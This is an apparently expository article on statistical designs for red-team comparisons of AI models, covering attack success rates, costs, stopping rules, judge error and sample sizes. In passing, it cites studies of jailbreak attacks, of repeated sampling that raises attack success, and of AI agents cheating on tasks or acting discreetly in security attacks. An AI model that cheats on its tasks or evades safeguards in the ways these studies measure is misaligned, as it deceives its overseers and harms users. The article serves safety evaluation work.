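# Sequential and adaptive designs for cost-efficient red-team comparisons

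## What a red-team comparison is and what it costs

Red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses before a malicious attacker does. It used to produce mainly a list of requests that got through. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe how evaluators now count these successes and use the counts to argue that one system is more vulnerable than another, that a new safeguard helped, or that one attack works better than others. A red-team comparison runs several attacks against several models to find out which model resists better or which attack works better.

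Developers use safety evaluations to decide whether a model is ready for release and which safeguards to release with it. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. Evaluators usually give each attack-model pair the same number of tries, fixed in advance. This design is simple and easy to defend, but it is often wasteful because a few dozen tries settle some questions while several hundred are not enough for others.

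### The parts of a comparison

Suppose an evaluator has six attacks, 200 goals and four target models, A, B, C and D. An attack is a method for getting the target model to do something it should refuse. A goal is one harmful request or forbidden outcome, such as deleting a file the user wanted to keep.

An attempt is one complete run of an attack on one goal. It may take one query to the target model or many. In *AMT-X* (2026), a study of attacks carried out over a conversation, successful attacks took a median of two turns, while one failed attack ran to fifteen. After each attempt, a judge decides whether the attack succeeded. The judge may be a person, another AI model, or a short program that checks, for example, whether a file still exists.

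A cell is one attack paired with one model, and the 24 cells form the grid. A cell's attack success rate (ASR) is the share of its attempts that the judge counts as successful. In a fixed balanced grid, the evaluator sets the number of attempts per cell in advance, and it is the same for every cell. One attempt at each of the example's 200 goals in each of the 24 cells comes to 4,800 attempts.

An observed ASR is an estimate. If attack 1 succeeds against model A on 30 of the 200 goals, the ASR is 15%, but another 200 goals of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different figure. The quantity being estimated, called the estimand, is the success rate over all goals of that kind. Chouldechova and colleagues draw the parallel with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one. Doctors want to know whether the new treatment would also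 be better for patients outside the trial. Similarly, a red-team comparison is meant to apply to goals outside the test, which it can do only if the two ASRs measure the same thing.

### The bill

*SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost of testing agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. Running 50 cases cost about $150 for Claude Opus 4.6, $250 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, or about $3, $5 and $0.50 per attempt. The example uses these prices for three of its models and assumes $3 for the fourth.

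| Target model | Price per attempt | One cell (200 attempts) | Six cells (1,200 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5.00 | $1,000 | $6,000 |
| B | $3.00 | $600 | $3,600 |
| C (assumed price) | $3.00 | $600 | $3,600 |
| D | $0.50 | $100 | $600 |
| Whole grid | | | $13,800 |

These prices cover one run of the agent per goal. Retrying a failed attack means paying for another run, and Xiong and colleagues list each additional round over the 50 cases at the same price as the first.

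The target models are rarely the only expense. Another model usually writes the attacks, which cost Xiong and colleagues about two cents per case, or $96 over 4,800 attempts. Analysing failures to improve the next try cost them about 20 cents per failed case. The attacker's share of the spending grows when the targets are cheap, as in *AMT-X*, where it was 31%.

Judging can cost almost nothing if a program does it, but a panel of models costs more. *StealthBench* (2026), which measures how discreetly AI agents carry out security attacks, used three judge models to score 771 agent runs on eight models. The evaluation cost $345.42 in total, and judging added about 18% to the cost of a run. Judging therefore cost roughly seven cents per verdict, and at that rate would cost about $330 for the example's grid.

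Published cost totals tend to omit human labor. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, counts charges for models and paid tools but leaves out servers, storage and analysts' review time. In the example, a reviewer who checked one verdict in ten, at three minutes each, would need 24 hours. Human attackers cost even more. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by Gray Swan, which also runs red-teaming competitions, reports over $1 million in prizes paid to participants across 19 contests.

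Then there is time. If each attempt takes ten minutes, 4,800 attempts take 800 machine-hours, or 20 hours on 40 machines side by side.

The price of an attempt mostly determines whether a sequential or adaptive design is worthwhile. *AMT-X* gives a price of 6.7 cents per attack for its conversations. At that price, the whole grid would cost about $320, and halving it would save less than a day of an analyst's pay. Agents cost more to test. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800, and the cost of all 242 agent runs in its data at about $46,000.

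### One comparison of two cells

Attack 1 succeeded on 30 of 200 goals against model A. If it succeeds on 18 of the same 200 goals against model B, the ASRs are 15% for A and 9% for B. Does B resist this attack better than A?

A statistical test starts from the null hypothesis, which is the assumption that the two cells have the same true ASR and that the six-point gap arose by chance. From the data, the evaluator computes a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value falls below a threshold, written α and usually set at 0.05, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis and declares a difference. Here the p-value is about 0.065, so the evaluator does not declare one.

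A type I error is declaring a difference where none exists, and α is the probability of that error the evaluator is willing to accept. At α = 0.05, an evaluator comparing two equally resistant models will declare a difference about one time in twenty. The evaluator can also miss a difference that does exist. The power of a test is the probability of detecting a true difference of a stated size. If the true rates were 15% and 9%, a test with 200 attempts in each of two cells would cost $1,600 in total and have a power of about 46%, so it would miss the difference slightly more than half the time.

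A confidence interval is more informative than the bare verdict. It is a range of values for the true difference, computed by a method which, over many repeated studies, would produce ranges that contain the truth in a stated share of them, usually 95%. For two observed rates a and b, each from n attempts, the usual approximation is

(a − b) ± 1.96 × √[ a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/n ]

With attack success rates of 15% and 9% and 200 attempts per cell, this gives a difference of 6 points, plus or minus 6.3. Model B may be anywhere from 12.3 points more resistant than Model A to 0.3 points less resistant. The formula treats the cells as two separate samples, but they share the same goals, and an analysis that matches them goal by goal usually gives a somewhat narrower interval.

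### Where equal allocation wastes effort

Suppose that after 30 goals, attack 2 has succeeded 21 times against A and 3 times against B. The rates are 70% and 10%, and the interval for the difference runs from about 40 to 80 points. The remaining 170 goals are very unlikely to reverse the order. In a fixed balanced grid, the evaluator still runs them, spending $850 on A and $510 on B for a more precise estimate of the difference.

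The same $1,360 would pay for 170 more goals against each model under attack 1, where the comparison is still unresolved. Increasing the attempts per cell from 200 to 370 raises the power to detect a true difference between 15% and 9% from about 46% to about 71%. If the observed rates held, the interval would narrow to 6 points plus or minus 4.7 and would no longer include zero. This calculation slightly overstates the advantage of an adaptive design, because a valid rule for stopping early requires somewhat stronger evidence than a single test at the end, and because the evaluator would have to obtain 170 more goals of the same kind.

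Real results also include both easy and hard comparisons. In a Gray Swan competition of November 2026, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against the most resistant of 24 models to 11.4% against the least. On the company's chemical misuse benchmark, the rate was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol. With 200 attempts per model, those rates would produce about three and five successes, and telling the two models apart reliably would take several thousand attempts each. Gray Swan also tests how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and gives every model the same amount of testing. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model goes through 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. The cheating rates range from 0.8% to 62.8%, and a fraction of those runs would have been enough to distinguish the highest from the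 lowest.

A cell can also remain unsettled because no attack in it succeeds. A model that fails on 1% of attempts has a 13% chance of withstanding 200 of them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that it takes 299 attempts without a success to keep the chance of wrongly certifying such a model below 5%. Whether a cell is settled therefore depends on the claim. Thirty attempts without a success are enough to show that a cell differs from one with a 70% success rate, but far too few to show that its true rate is under 1%.

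Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, analyzed existing results for 206 models that handle both images and text. Stopping as soon as the confidence interval for a model's score had narrowed to plus or minus 2.5 points saved 80% of the cost. That figure is for scoring one model at a time on ordinary benchmarks, with a fairly generous tolerance, so it should not be applied to comparisons between models with similar scores. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on cheaper evaluation, warn that such comparisons may need almost the full test.

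### Three adaptive choices

Evaluators can reduce the cost of a comparison by checking results as they come in and stopping when they look clear, but ordinary significance tests do not allow this. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) reports that practitioners often assemble as few as 10 to 50 test cases and decide midway what to sample and when to stop. The 5% error rate of an ordinary test assumes a single analysis at a sample size that does not depend on the results. If an evaluator tests after every batch and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, each test adds another chance of a false positive, and the type I error rate rises above 5%.

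Factories and hospitals faced this problem long before AI laboratories did. Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s allowed inspectors to accept or reject a batch of goods as soon as they had enough evidence, and in the 1970s statisticians devised rules for ending clinical trials early. Most methods for red-team comparisons come from these two lines of work. Evaluators use the results so far to decide what to do next, under rules that keep the error rate at its intended level, and they have three choices to make.

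One way to reduce the cost is to stop a comparison early. The evaluator can end the comparison under attack 2 after 30 goals because the difference is already clear, or abandon another because it is unlikely to show a difference that matters.

Where to send the next attempt is a separate choice. An evaluator who plans to spend the whole budget can still move attempts from settled cells to doubtful ones. Ling and colleagues point out that fixed-budget methods redistribute the cost without reducing it; the gain is a better answer for the same money. They also note that working in stages can lengthen a study. All 4,800 attempts of a fixed grid can run at once, but an adaptive evaluator has to wait for the verdicts on one batch before choosing the next.

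The evaluator must also decide how strict to be when testing many claims. Four models make six pairs, so six attacks give 36 comparisons between models. If all four models were equally resistant to each attack, and each test used α = 0.05, the evaluator should expect 1.8 false differences. A valid stopping rule for each comparison does not correct for the number of comparisons. Arviv and colleagues use such a rule but, for simplicity, leave out the correction for multiple comparisons. A stricter threshold on each test reduces false claims but requires more attempts, because every real difference then needs more evidence to count.

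## Stating the claim before any query is sent

In the running example, attack 1 succeeded on 15% of goals against model A and on 9% against model B. To interpret this gap, an evaluator has to know what the two percentages estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues define the estimand by three choices: the criteria for success, the distribution of goals, and the conditions of the attack, such as how many tries the attacker gets and how the target model is configured. Changing any of these changes the estimand, even though the result is still called ASR.

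They argue that a comparison must meet two requirements. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the two estimands are worth comparing. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail this requirement however many patients it enrolled. The second is measurement validity, which means that the observed ASRs measure those estimands. This depends on the goals in the test set and on the judge.

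The full claim in the example might be: "Attack 1 succeeds less often against model B than against model A on goals like those in our test set, in one attempt of at most ten turns with default model settings. Success means that an expert applying our written policy would call the response a violation."

Published comparisons often fall short of this. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined one in which Huang and colleagues (2023) reported an ASR of 89% for their own attack and 31% for a rival. Huang and colleagues drew 392 responses per goal for their own attack and kept the most promising one, but drew only one response per goal for the rival. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 98%, so the two ASRs don't measure the same thing.

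To see how much the extra tries mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to two older chat models, Llama 2 7B and 13B. They drew 49 responses to each request under each of 49 decoding settings, which control how randomly a model picks its next word, and added two more random settings. Under nearly every setting, about 20% of the 13B model's responses succeeded, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose steeply as randomness increased. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others, and with 49 tries even a small chance can produce a success.

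They then sent 160 other requests to the 7B model with no attack, 50 times each at the most random setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one response succeeded. In an earlier study of the same model, the best of 17 attacks reached 88%, and many of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a new attack has to beat plain repetition before anyone credits its success to its design.

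The goals can also undermine a comparison. The earlier study reported ASRs above 80% for political misuse on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues compared its ten political requests with the provider's policy and found that complying would clearly break the policy for one request, be borderline for seven, and be clearly allowed for two.

### Five claims and their data

Evaluators usually want to make one of five claims. In the table, p(1, A) is the true success rate of attack 1 against model A.

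| Claim | Quantity | Data |
|---|---|---|
| B resists attack 1 better than A | p(1, A) − p(1, B) | Two cells, same goals |
| B resists better on average | Weighted average of p(i, A) − p(i, B) over attacks i | Every attack on both models, with weights fixed in advance |
| A's rate is below a limit | p(1, A) against, say, 1% | One cell, with many attempts if the rate is near the limit |
| The models rank D, B, A, C | The order of all four rates | All models, with most attempts on close neighbors |
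| B is safer under its strongest attack | Largest p(i, A) against largest p(i, B) | Every plausible strongest attack on each model |

An average over attacks depends on its weights, so the evaluator should state them. If attack 1 gives a gap of 6 points and attack 2 a gap of 60, the equally weighted average is 33 points, nearly all of it from attack 2. An evaluator who expects real attackers to use attack 1 nine times in ten would get 11.4 points from the same data. The evaluator should also say whether the claim covers only the attacks in the grid or attacks in general. Six attacks are a very small sample of attacks in general, however many goals are added.

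The strongest attack may differ from model to model, so the last claim needs a search in both columns of the grid. The claim is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the best single attack or to all the attacks combined. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 30 of 200 goals against model A. The best single attack has a rate of 15%, but if the two succeed on entirely different goals, an attacker who can try both will succeed on 30%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published papers use the same label, "Top-1", for both quantities. Both also tend to rise with the number of attacks in the pool, so a model that faced ten attacks will look weaker than an equally resistant one that faced three. The highest observed rate also tends to overstate the true one, because an attack can rank first partly by luck.

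### What counts as one observation

If the evaluator makes five attempts at each of the 200 goals in a cell, the resulting 1,000 verdicts carry less information than verdicts from 1,000 attempts at different goals. Some goals are easier than others, so the result of one attempt partly predicts the result of the next attempt at the same goal. The correlation between the results of two attempts at the same goal, written ρ, is 0 if all goals are equally hard and 1 if repeated attempts always agree.

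With m attempts per goal and a true rate p, the average result for one goal has variance

p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

Independent attempts would give p(1 − p)/m. The ratio between the two is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of attempts divided by the design effect. With five attempts per goal and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3, so 1,000 attempts are equivalent to about 333 independent ones. At an ASR of 15%, the 95% interval is plus or minus 3.8 points, compared with the 2.2 points an evaluator would report if they ignored the correlation.

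Correlations of this size are realistic. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran three attacks on 159 goals. They used a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β, to model how the success probability varies between goals (this α is not the type I error rate). They report that common attacks often have α below 1 and β below 2. For a beta distribution, ρ equals 1/(α + β + 1), so those values imply a correlation above 0.25. Five attempts at each of 200 goals would then give less information than 500 independent observations.

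Repeating attempts on the same goals also adds only a limited amount of information. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of goals divided by ρ, which is 400 for 200 goals at ρ = 0.5. Against model A, at $5 per attempt, going from one attempt per goal to five costs an extra $4,000 and adds the equivalent of 133 observations. Running 200 new goals once each would cost $1,000 and add 200 observations, but the goals would have to be written first.

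This arithmetic applies to claims about a whole kind of goal. If the claim covers only the 200 listed goals, differences in difficulty between them no longer add sampling error, and repeated attempts help much more. Comparing two models goal by goal also removes some of the variation, because a goal that is easy against one model is often easy against the other. Tests on discordant pairs, the goals on which an attack succeeds against only one of the two models, use this matching.

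Attacks that learn as they run also make results depend on one another. When an attack adapts each message to the model's last reply, a conversation of twelve queries yields one verdict on one goal. Some attacks also carry what they learn from one goal to the next, so a lucky discovery early on can raise the success rate on every later goal. For these attacks, the independent unit is the whole campaign, which is one run through all the goals from a fresh start. A single campaign gives little information about how much the next would differ, even if it covers 200 goals.

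The evaluator can run several campaigns, or let the attack learn on separate goals and freeze it before the test. Freezing the attack makes the goal the unit of analysis again, but the claim then covers only the frozen attack.

### Success within k attempts

If each attempt at a goal succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

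An attack that succeeds on 5% of attempts has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 independent attempts. The two figures support different claims. The single-attempt rate may describe an attacker whom the provider blocks after one suspicious conversation, and the ten-attempt rate may describe one who can keep trying.

Evaluators cannot simply put a cell's average rate into the formula, because some goals are easier to achieve than others. If half the goals have a 10% chance of success per attempt and the other half have none, the average is 5%, but the success rate within 10 attempts is 33%. If attempts always succeed on one goal in twenty and never on the rest, the success rate stays at 5% however many attempts the attacker makes.

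The ranking of two attacks can therefore reverse as the number of attempts, k, grows. In Feng and colleagues' tests on GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a higher success rate than another on a single attempt but a lower one by 15 attempts. By 1,000 attempts, the first had succeeded on 75% of goals and the second on 93%. In their model, the share of goals not yet achieved after k attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to k^(−α), so it falls faster for an attack with a larger α.

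The same model can reduce the number of attempts needed. From 100 attempts per goal, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Applying the simple formula to each goal's observed rate gave an average error of 12 points, partly because the formula predicts no success for any goal that had none in 100 attempts. The prediction depends on the beta distribution fitting well for success rates near zero, where 100 attempts reveal little about any single goal.

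An evaluator who does not want to commit to one value of k can estimate the whole curve. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) did this for AI agents in *Helpful to a Fault*. They tried up to ten attack strategies on each of 176 requests, stopped at the first success, and recorded how many strategies it took. They treated a request that resisted all ten as censored, because they knew only that it needed more than ten.

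Their method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator from medical survival analysis, also handles goals that the evaluator stopped testing early. At each attempt it uses only the goals still under test. Suppose attack 3 succeeds on 20 of 200 goals at the first attempt. The evaluator then drops 80 of the other 180 goals to save money, and the second attempt succeeds on 10 of the remaining 100. The estimated share still resisting is (1 − 20/200) × (1 − 10/100) = 81%, so the estimated success rate within two attempts is 19%. Counting the dropped goals as failures would give 15%, and leaving them out would give 25%.

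The estimate is valid only if the decision to drop a goal did not depend on its chance of succeeding later. An evaluator who dropped the 80 goals that looked least likely to succeed would get an estimate that is too high.

Talokar and colleagues also reduce each curve to one number by adding up its height after each strategy. With ten strategies, the total is 5 if half the requests succeed at the first strategy and no more succeed after that, but 0.5 if the same half succeed only at the tenth. The five models they tested kept broadly the same order whatever the number of strategies, so a larger budget does not always change a ranking.

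Attack rankings may be less stable. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five conversational attacks on 159 goals under two budgets. The generous budget followed each attack's original paper and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target model. The limited budget allowed ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. The table gives the attacks' ASRs against GPT-5, with letters replacing their names. In the first two columns of figures, each attack uses the judge from its own paper.

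| Attack | Generous budget | Limited budget | Limited budget, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| W | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| Y | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Z | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

Attack V leads under the generous budget and attack W under the limited one. A claim that one attack beats another must therefore state the budget in turns, retries and restarts, and the budget must be the same for both attacks. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, instead propose discounting successes that took many calls to the target model. Under their settings, a success that used the whole budget counts as 0.8. The size of the discount is a choice, and they recommend reporting the ordinary ASR beside the discounted score.

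### When the judge is wrong

Attack W drops from first place to last when Zhang and colleagues require three judges to agree, with the same target model and budget. W's own judge was evidently far more lenient than the other two. Agreement among judges does not prove success, and only a comparison with careful human labels can show how often a judge is wrong.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes an audit of this kind. Its authors ran five attacks against four open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. An automatic judge screened the responses, and people then rated those it flagged as harmful from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The authors supplied 2,370 of the 6,642 human labels, and hired labelers supplied the other 4,272. In a check of 90 assignments, the authors agreed with the labelers on 95%.

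The paper then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, chosen so that half were harmful for every pairing of attack and model. Many of the judges did little better than guessing. When the requests used no attack, one widely used judge was right on 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

The sample was hard to judge because it contained only responses that had already fooled or convinced one judge. It left out the plain refusals that make up most of a red-team test and that judges usually get right. Talokar and colleagues had people check their judges' verdicts on agent conversations and found far fewer errors. When the judge counted a goal as achieved, it was right 99% of the time, and it caught 94% of the goals that were achieved. A judge's accuracy therefore has to be measured on responses like those in the comparison.

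The correction for judge error needs two figures. Sensitivity, written Se, is the share of truly successful attempts that the judge counts as successes. Specificity, Sp, is the share of failed attempts that it counts as failures. If the true success rate is p, the judge will report on average

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

The first term counts the successes that the judge catches, and the second the failures that it mistakes for successes. Solving for p gives

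p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This formula comes from Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a method for choosing which responses to label. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the formula corrects model A's observed 15% to 11.8% and model B's 9% to 4.7%.

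In this case the judge has the same error rates on both models, and the true gap of 7.1 points shrinks to an observed gap of 6. Equal error rates shrink every difference by the factor Se + Sp − 1, but they cannot create a difference between models whose true rates are the same.

If a judge's error rates differ between two models, it can report a difference where none exists. Suppose both models have a true attack success rate of 10% and the judge's sensitivity is 90% for both, but its specificity is 95% for model A and 99% for model B. The judge will report 13.5% for A and 9.9% for B on average. With 200 attempts per cell, the evaluator would probably not declare a difference. With 2,000, the interval around the biased estimate would be narrower, and the evaluator would falsely declare a difference more than nine times in ten.

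A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still bias the comparison between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which the judge is right 80% of the time on each of two models, both with a true rate of 50%, but its labels give rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other. They also cite an earlier study in which the choice of judge changed which Claude model appeared safer. A rule-based judge gave 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge built on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

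*Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) compared two popular judges on 5.3 million responses and found that the gap between their ASRs reached 25% for particular attacks and 24% across models. It also notes that false positives accumulate when an attack makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, an attack that gets 50 tries per goal and produces only harmless responses will appear to succeed on 64% of goals.

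This may explain a reversal in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, where an attack based on mass repetition ranked first in one comparison by the judge's count but last after correction. The paper corrects each ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also rated harmful. That removes false positives but leaves out the successes the judge missed, since nobody labeled the responses it had passed as safe.

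Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, measured how unequal errors affect a reported difference. The study tested whether pressure from the user made six models assert more falsehoods about invented films, cities and scientists. In a balanced sample, the automatic judge agreed with a reference rater on 92% of responses. On 300 matched cases, however, one kind of pressure raised the rate of false assertions by 9.3 points according to the judge, but by 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero, according to the reference rater. The experiment shows that two judges can disagree about a difference even when they agree on most responses, but it cannot show which was right because the reference rater was itself an AI model.

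The correction formula can allow for unequal errors if the evaluator estimates sensitivity and specificity separately for each model and attack, but this takes many labels. In another of his comparisons, Crayton had 48 labeled responses per condition, and the corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. When the reference rater scored all the matched cases, the difference was 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that a weak judge makes the correction even less precise, because the denominator Se + Sp − 1 is then close to zero. If it is 0.15, an error of one point in the observed rate becomes nearly seven points in the corrected rate.

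Beyer and colleagues suggest that people check about 100 responses for each new attack or defense. At three minutes per response, doing this in all 24 cells of the example would take 120 hours. For a single comparison, reviewing only the verdicts that decide it can take much less time. Attack 1 has 48 successes against models A and B together, which a reviewer could check in under two and a half hours. To look for missed successes, the reviewer would also need to label a random sample of the 352 failures from both models, without knowing which model produced each response.

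## How many queries a fixed grid needs

Once the evaluator has stated the claim and measured the judge's errors, they can work out how many goals a comparison needs. All 24 cells in a fixed balanced grid are the same size, so each must be large enough to settle the hardest comparison the evaluator wants to make.

### Two separate samples

Suppose first that each model faces its own set of n goals, with one attempt per goal, and that the true success rates are p₁ and p₂. The observed difference varies around the true one with a standard error of

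√{ [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n }

At α = 0.05, the test declares a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, the observed gap would clear the bar only half the time, and the power would be 50%. For 80% power the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors larger again, or 2.80 in all. Solving for n gives the standard formula, which Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, sets out for medical studies:

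n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

To distinguish a 30% rate from a 20% rate, the evaluator needs 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or 291 goals per model. With 200 goals per model, the standard error of the difference is 4.3 points, so the true 10-point gap is 2.33 standard errors and the power is about 64%.

Telling 10% from 5% takes more goals, about 432 per model. Low rates vary less from sample to sample, which reduces the number needed, but the gap is half as large and the formula divides by the square of the gap. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) points out that halving the gap quadruples the sample if nothing else changes. Its slightly different version of the formula gives 294 and 435 for the two cases.

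The table shows the calculation for several pairs of rates, using the example's prices of $5 per attempt for model A and $3 for model B. The first row uses an exact test because its sample is too small to meet Gan's condition for the formula, which requires at least five expected successes and five expected failures per group.

| True rates | Goals per model for 80% power | Cost on models A and B |
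|---|---|---|
| 70% and 10% | 12 | $96 |
| 30% and 20% | 291 | $2,328 |
| 15% and 9% | 457 | $3,656 |
| 10% and 5% | 432 | $3,456 |
| 2.3% and 1.4% | 3,516 | $28,128 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,670 | $37,360 |

The fifth row uses the rates of the two GPT-6.2 models on Gray Swan's chemical misuse benchmark. The last row is Kaur's figure for detecting a halved harm rate in a model that fails 1% of the time. For low rates, a useful shortcut is to count successes instead of attempts. Detecting that one model's rate is half the other's takes roughly 65 to 70 successes across both models combined, whether they come from 900 attempts or 9,000.

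All of these figures depend on a difference the evaluator must assume beforehand. Hickey and colleagues recommend planning for the smallest difference that would matter in practice, which is a question for subject experts rather than the statistician. Planning for the difference one hopes to find is risky. If the evaluator runs 291 goals to tell 30% from 20% and the true rates are 29% and 21%, the power is 61% instead of 80%.

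In the running example, attack 1 needs 457 goals per model to distinguish 15% from 9%. A fixed balanced grid of that size would cost about $31,500 instead of $13,800, and it would run 457 goals per model under attack 2, where a dozen would probably be enough.

### The same goals for both models

Red-team evaluators usually send the same goals to every model, in which case the formula above can greatly overestimate the number of queries needed. Only discordant pairs, the goals on which an attack succeeds against one model and fails against the other, contribute to the difference between two models.

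McNemar's test uses this fact. Let b be the number of goals on which the attack succeeds only against model A, and c the number on which it succeeds only against model B. If the models are equally resistant, each discordant pair is as likely to fall on one side as on the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The test statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and the evaluator declares a difference if it is above 1.96 or below −1.96. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses the test in this way to compare ten models that screen prompts for harmful content, all of them run on the same 1,445 prompts.

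Attack 1 succeeded on 30 of 200 goals against A and on 18 against B, so b − c is 12 however many of those goals overlap. If 16 of the 18 goals also succeeded against A, then b = 14 and c = 2. The statistic is 12/√16 = 3.0, with a p-value of 0.003, and the evaluator can declare a difference. If only three goals overlap, then b = 27 and c = 15. The statistic falls to 1.85, with a p-value of 0.064, almost the same as for separate samples.

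The number of goals that a paired comparison needs is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

where δ is the true difference and d is the true share of discordant goals. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, uses an equivalent form. If the shares just described were the true ones, 167 goals would be enough in the case with much overlap, where d is 8%, and about 450 in the case with little, where d is 21%. Pairing would therefore bring the comparison within the 200 goals the evaluator already has, or save almost nothing.

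Evaluators rarely know d in advance, though it can't be smaller than the difference itself. A pilot run or earlier tests of similar models can give a rough value. Kotawala calculated that the paired test needed fewer questions in all 40 comparisons between five open-weight models on four ordinary benchmarks, by a median factor of 2.15 (range 1.33 to 5.39). Those benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, where models tend to miss the same hard questions. Two models with different safety training may fail on different goals, so an evaluator should not count on a twofold reduction without a pilot.

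Even with pairing, 11 of the 40 comparisons had too few questions for 80% power. The 11 included all seven comparisons with gaps of two points or less, and none with a gap above five.

Kotawala also examined gaps concentrated in certain subjects. On a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, two models were 6.6 points apart, and a few hundred questions seemed enough to separate them. After accounting for the grouping by subject, the number needed rose to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. Fourteen subjects are few for estimating this effect, but the same problem could easily occur in red teaming. If model B is better than A only on goals about fraud, support for a claim about harmful requests in general depends on how many categories the evaluator has sampled, and adding more fraud goals will not help much.

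Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The exact version, which calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly, was too cautious, with a type I error rate rarely much above 3%. The error rate of the version with z sometimes exceeded 5%, but never by more than 0.4 points. They recommend a compromise, the mid-p test, which gives the observed split half its usual weight. Its error rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios. To detect a 25-point difference with 80% power, it needed 43 pairs on average, against 49 for the exact test.

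### When no attempt succeeds

Neither formula is much use when an attack never succeeds. If the true success rate is p and attempts are independent, each one fails with probability 1 − p, so the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is

(1 − p)^n

The evaluator can turn this around and ask which values of p would make a clean result surprising. Setting the chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

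p ≈ 3/n

If n attempts produce no successes, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For 200 attempts, the limit is 1.5%. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, lists how many trials without a success are needed to bound the rate: 29 for below 10%, 299 for below 1% and 2,995 for below 0.1%.

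If attack 4 fails on all 200 goals against both A and B, the evaluator has not shown that the two are equally safe. Either could have an attack success rate of up to about 1.5%, and one rate could be many times the other.

A clean result puts an upper limit only on the rate of successes that the judge detects. If the judge's sensitivity is 90%, the limit on the true success rate rises from 1.5% to about 1.7% (1.5% / 0.9).

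Kaur's figure of 299 prompts for a 1% harm rate comes from the same formula, and the number of prompts needed grows tenfold each time the rate falls by a factor of ten.

| True success rate | Chance that 200 attempts show no success | Attempts that reduce this chance to 5% | Cost against model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 299 | $1,495 |
| 0.1% | 82% | 2,995 | $14,975 |
| 0.01% | 98% | 29,956 | $149,780 |

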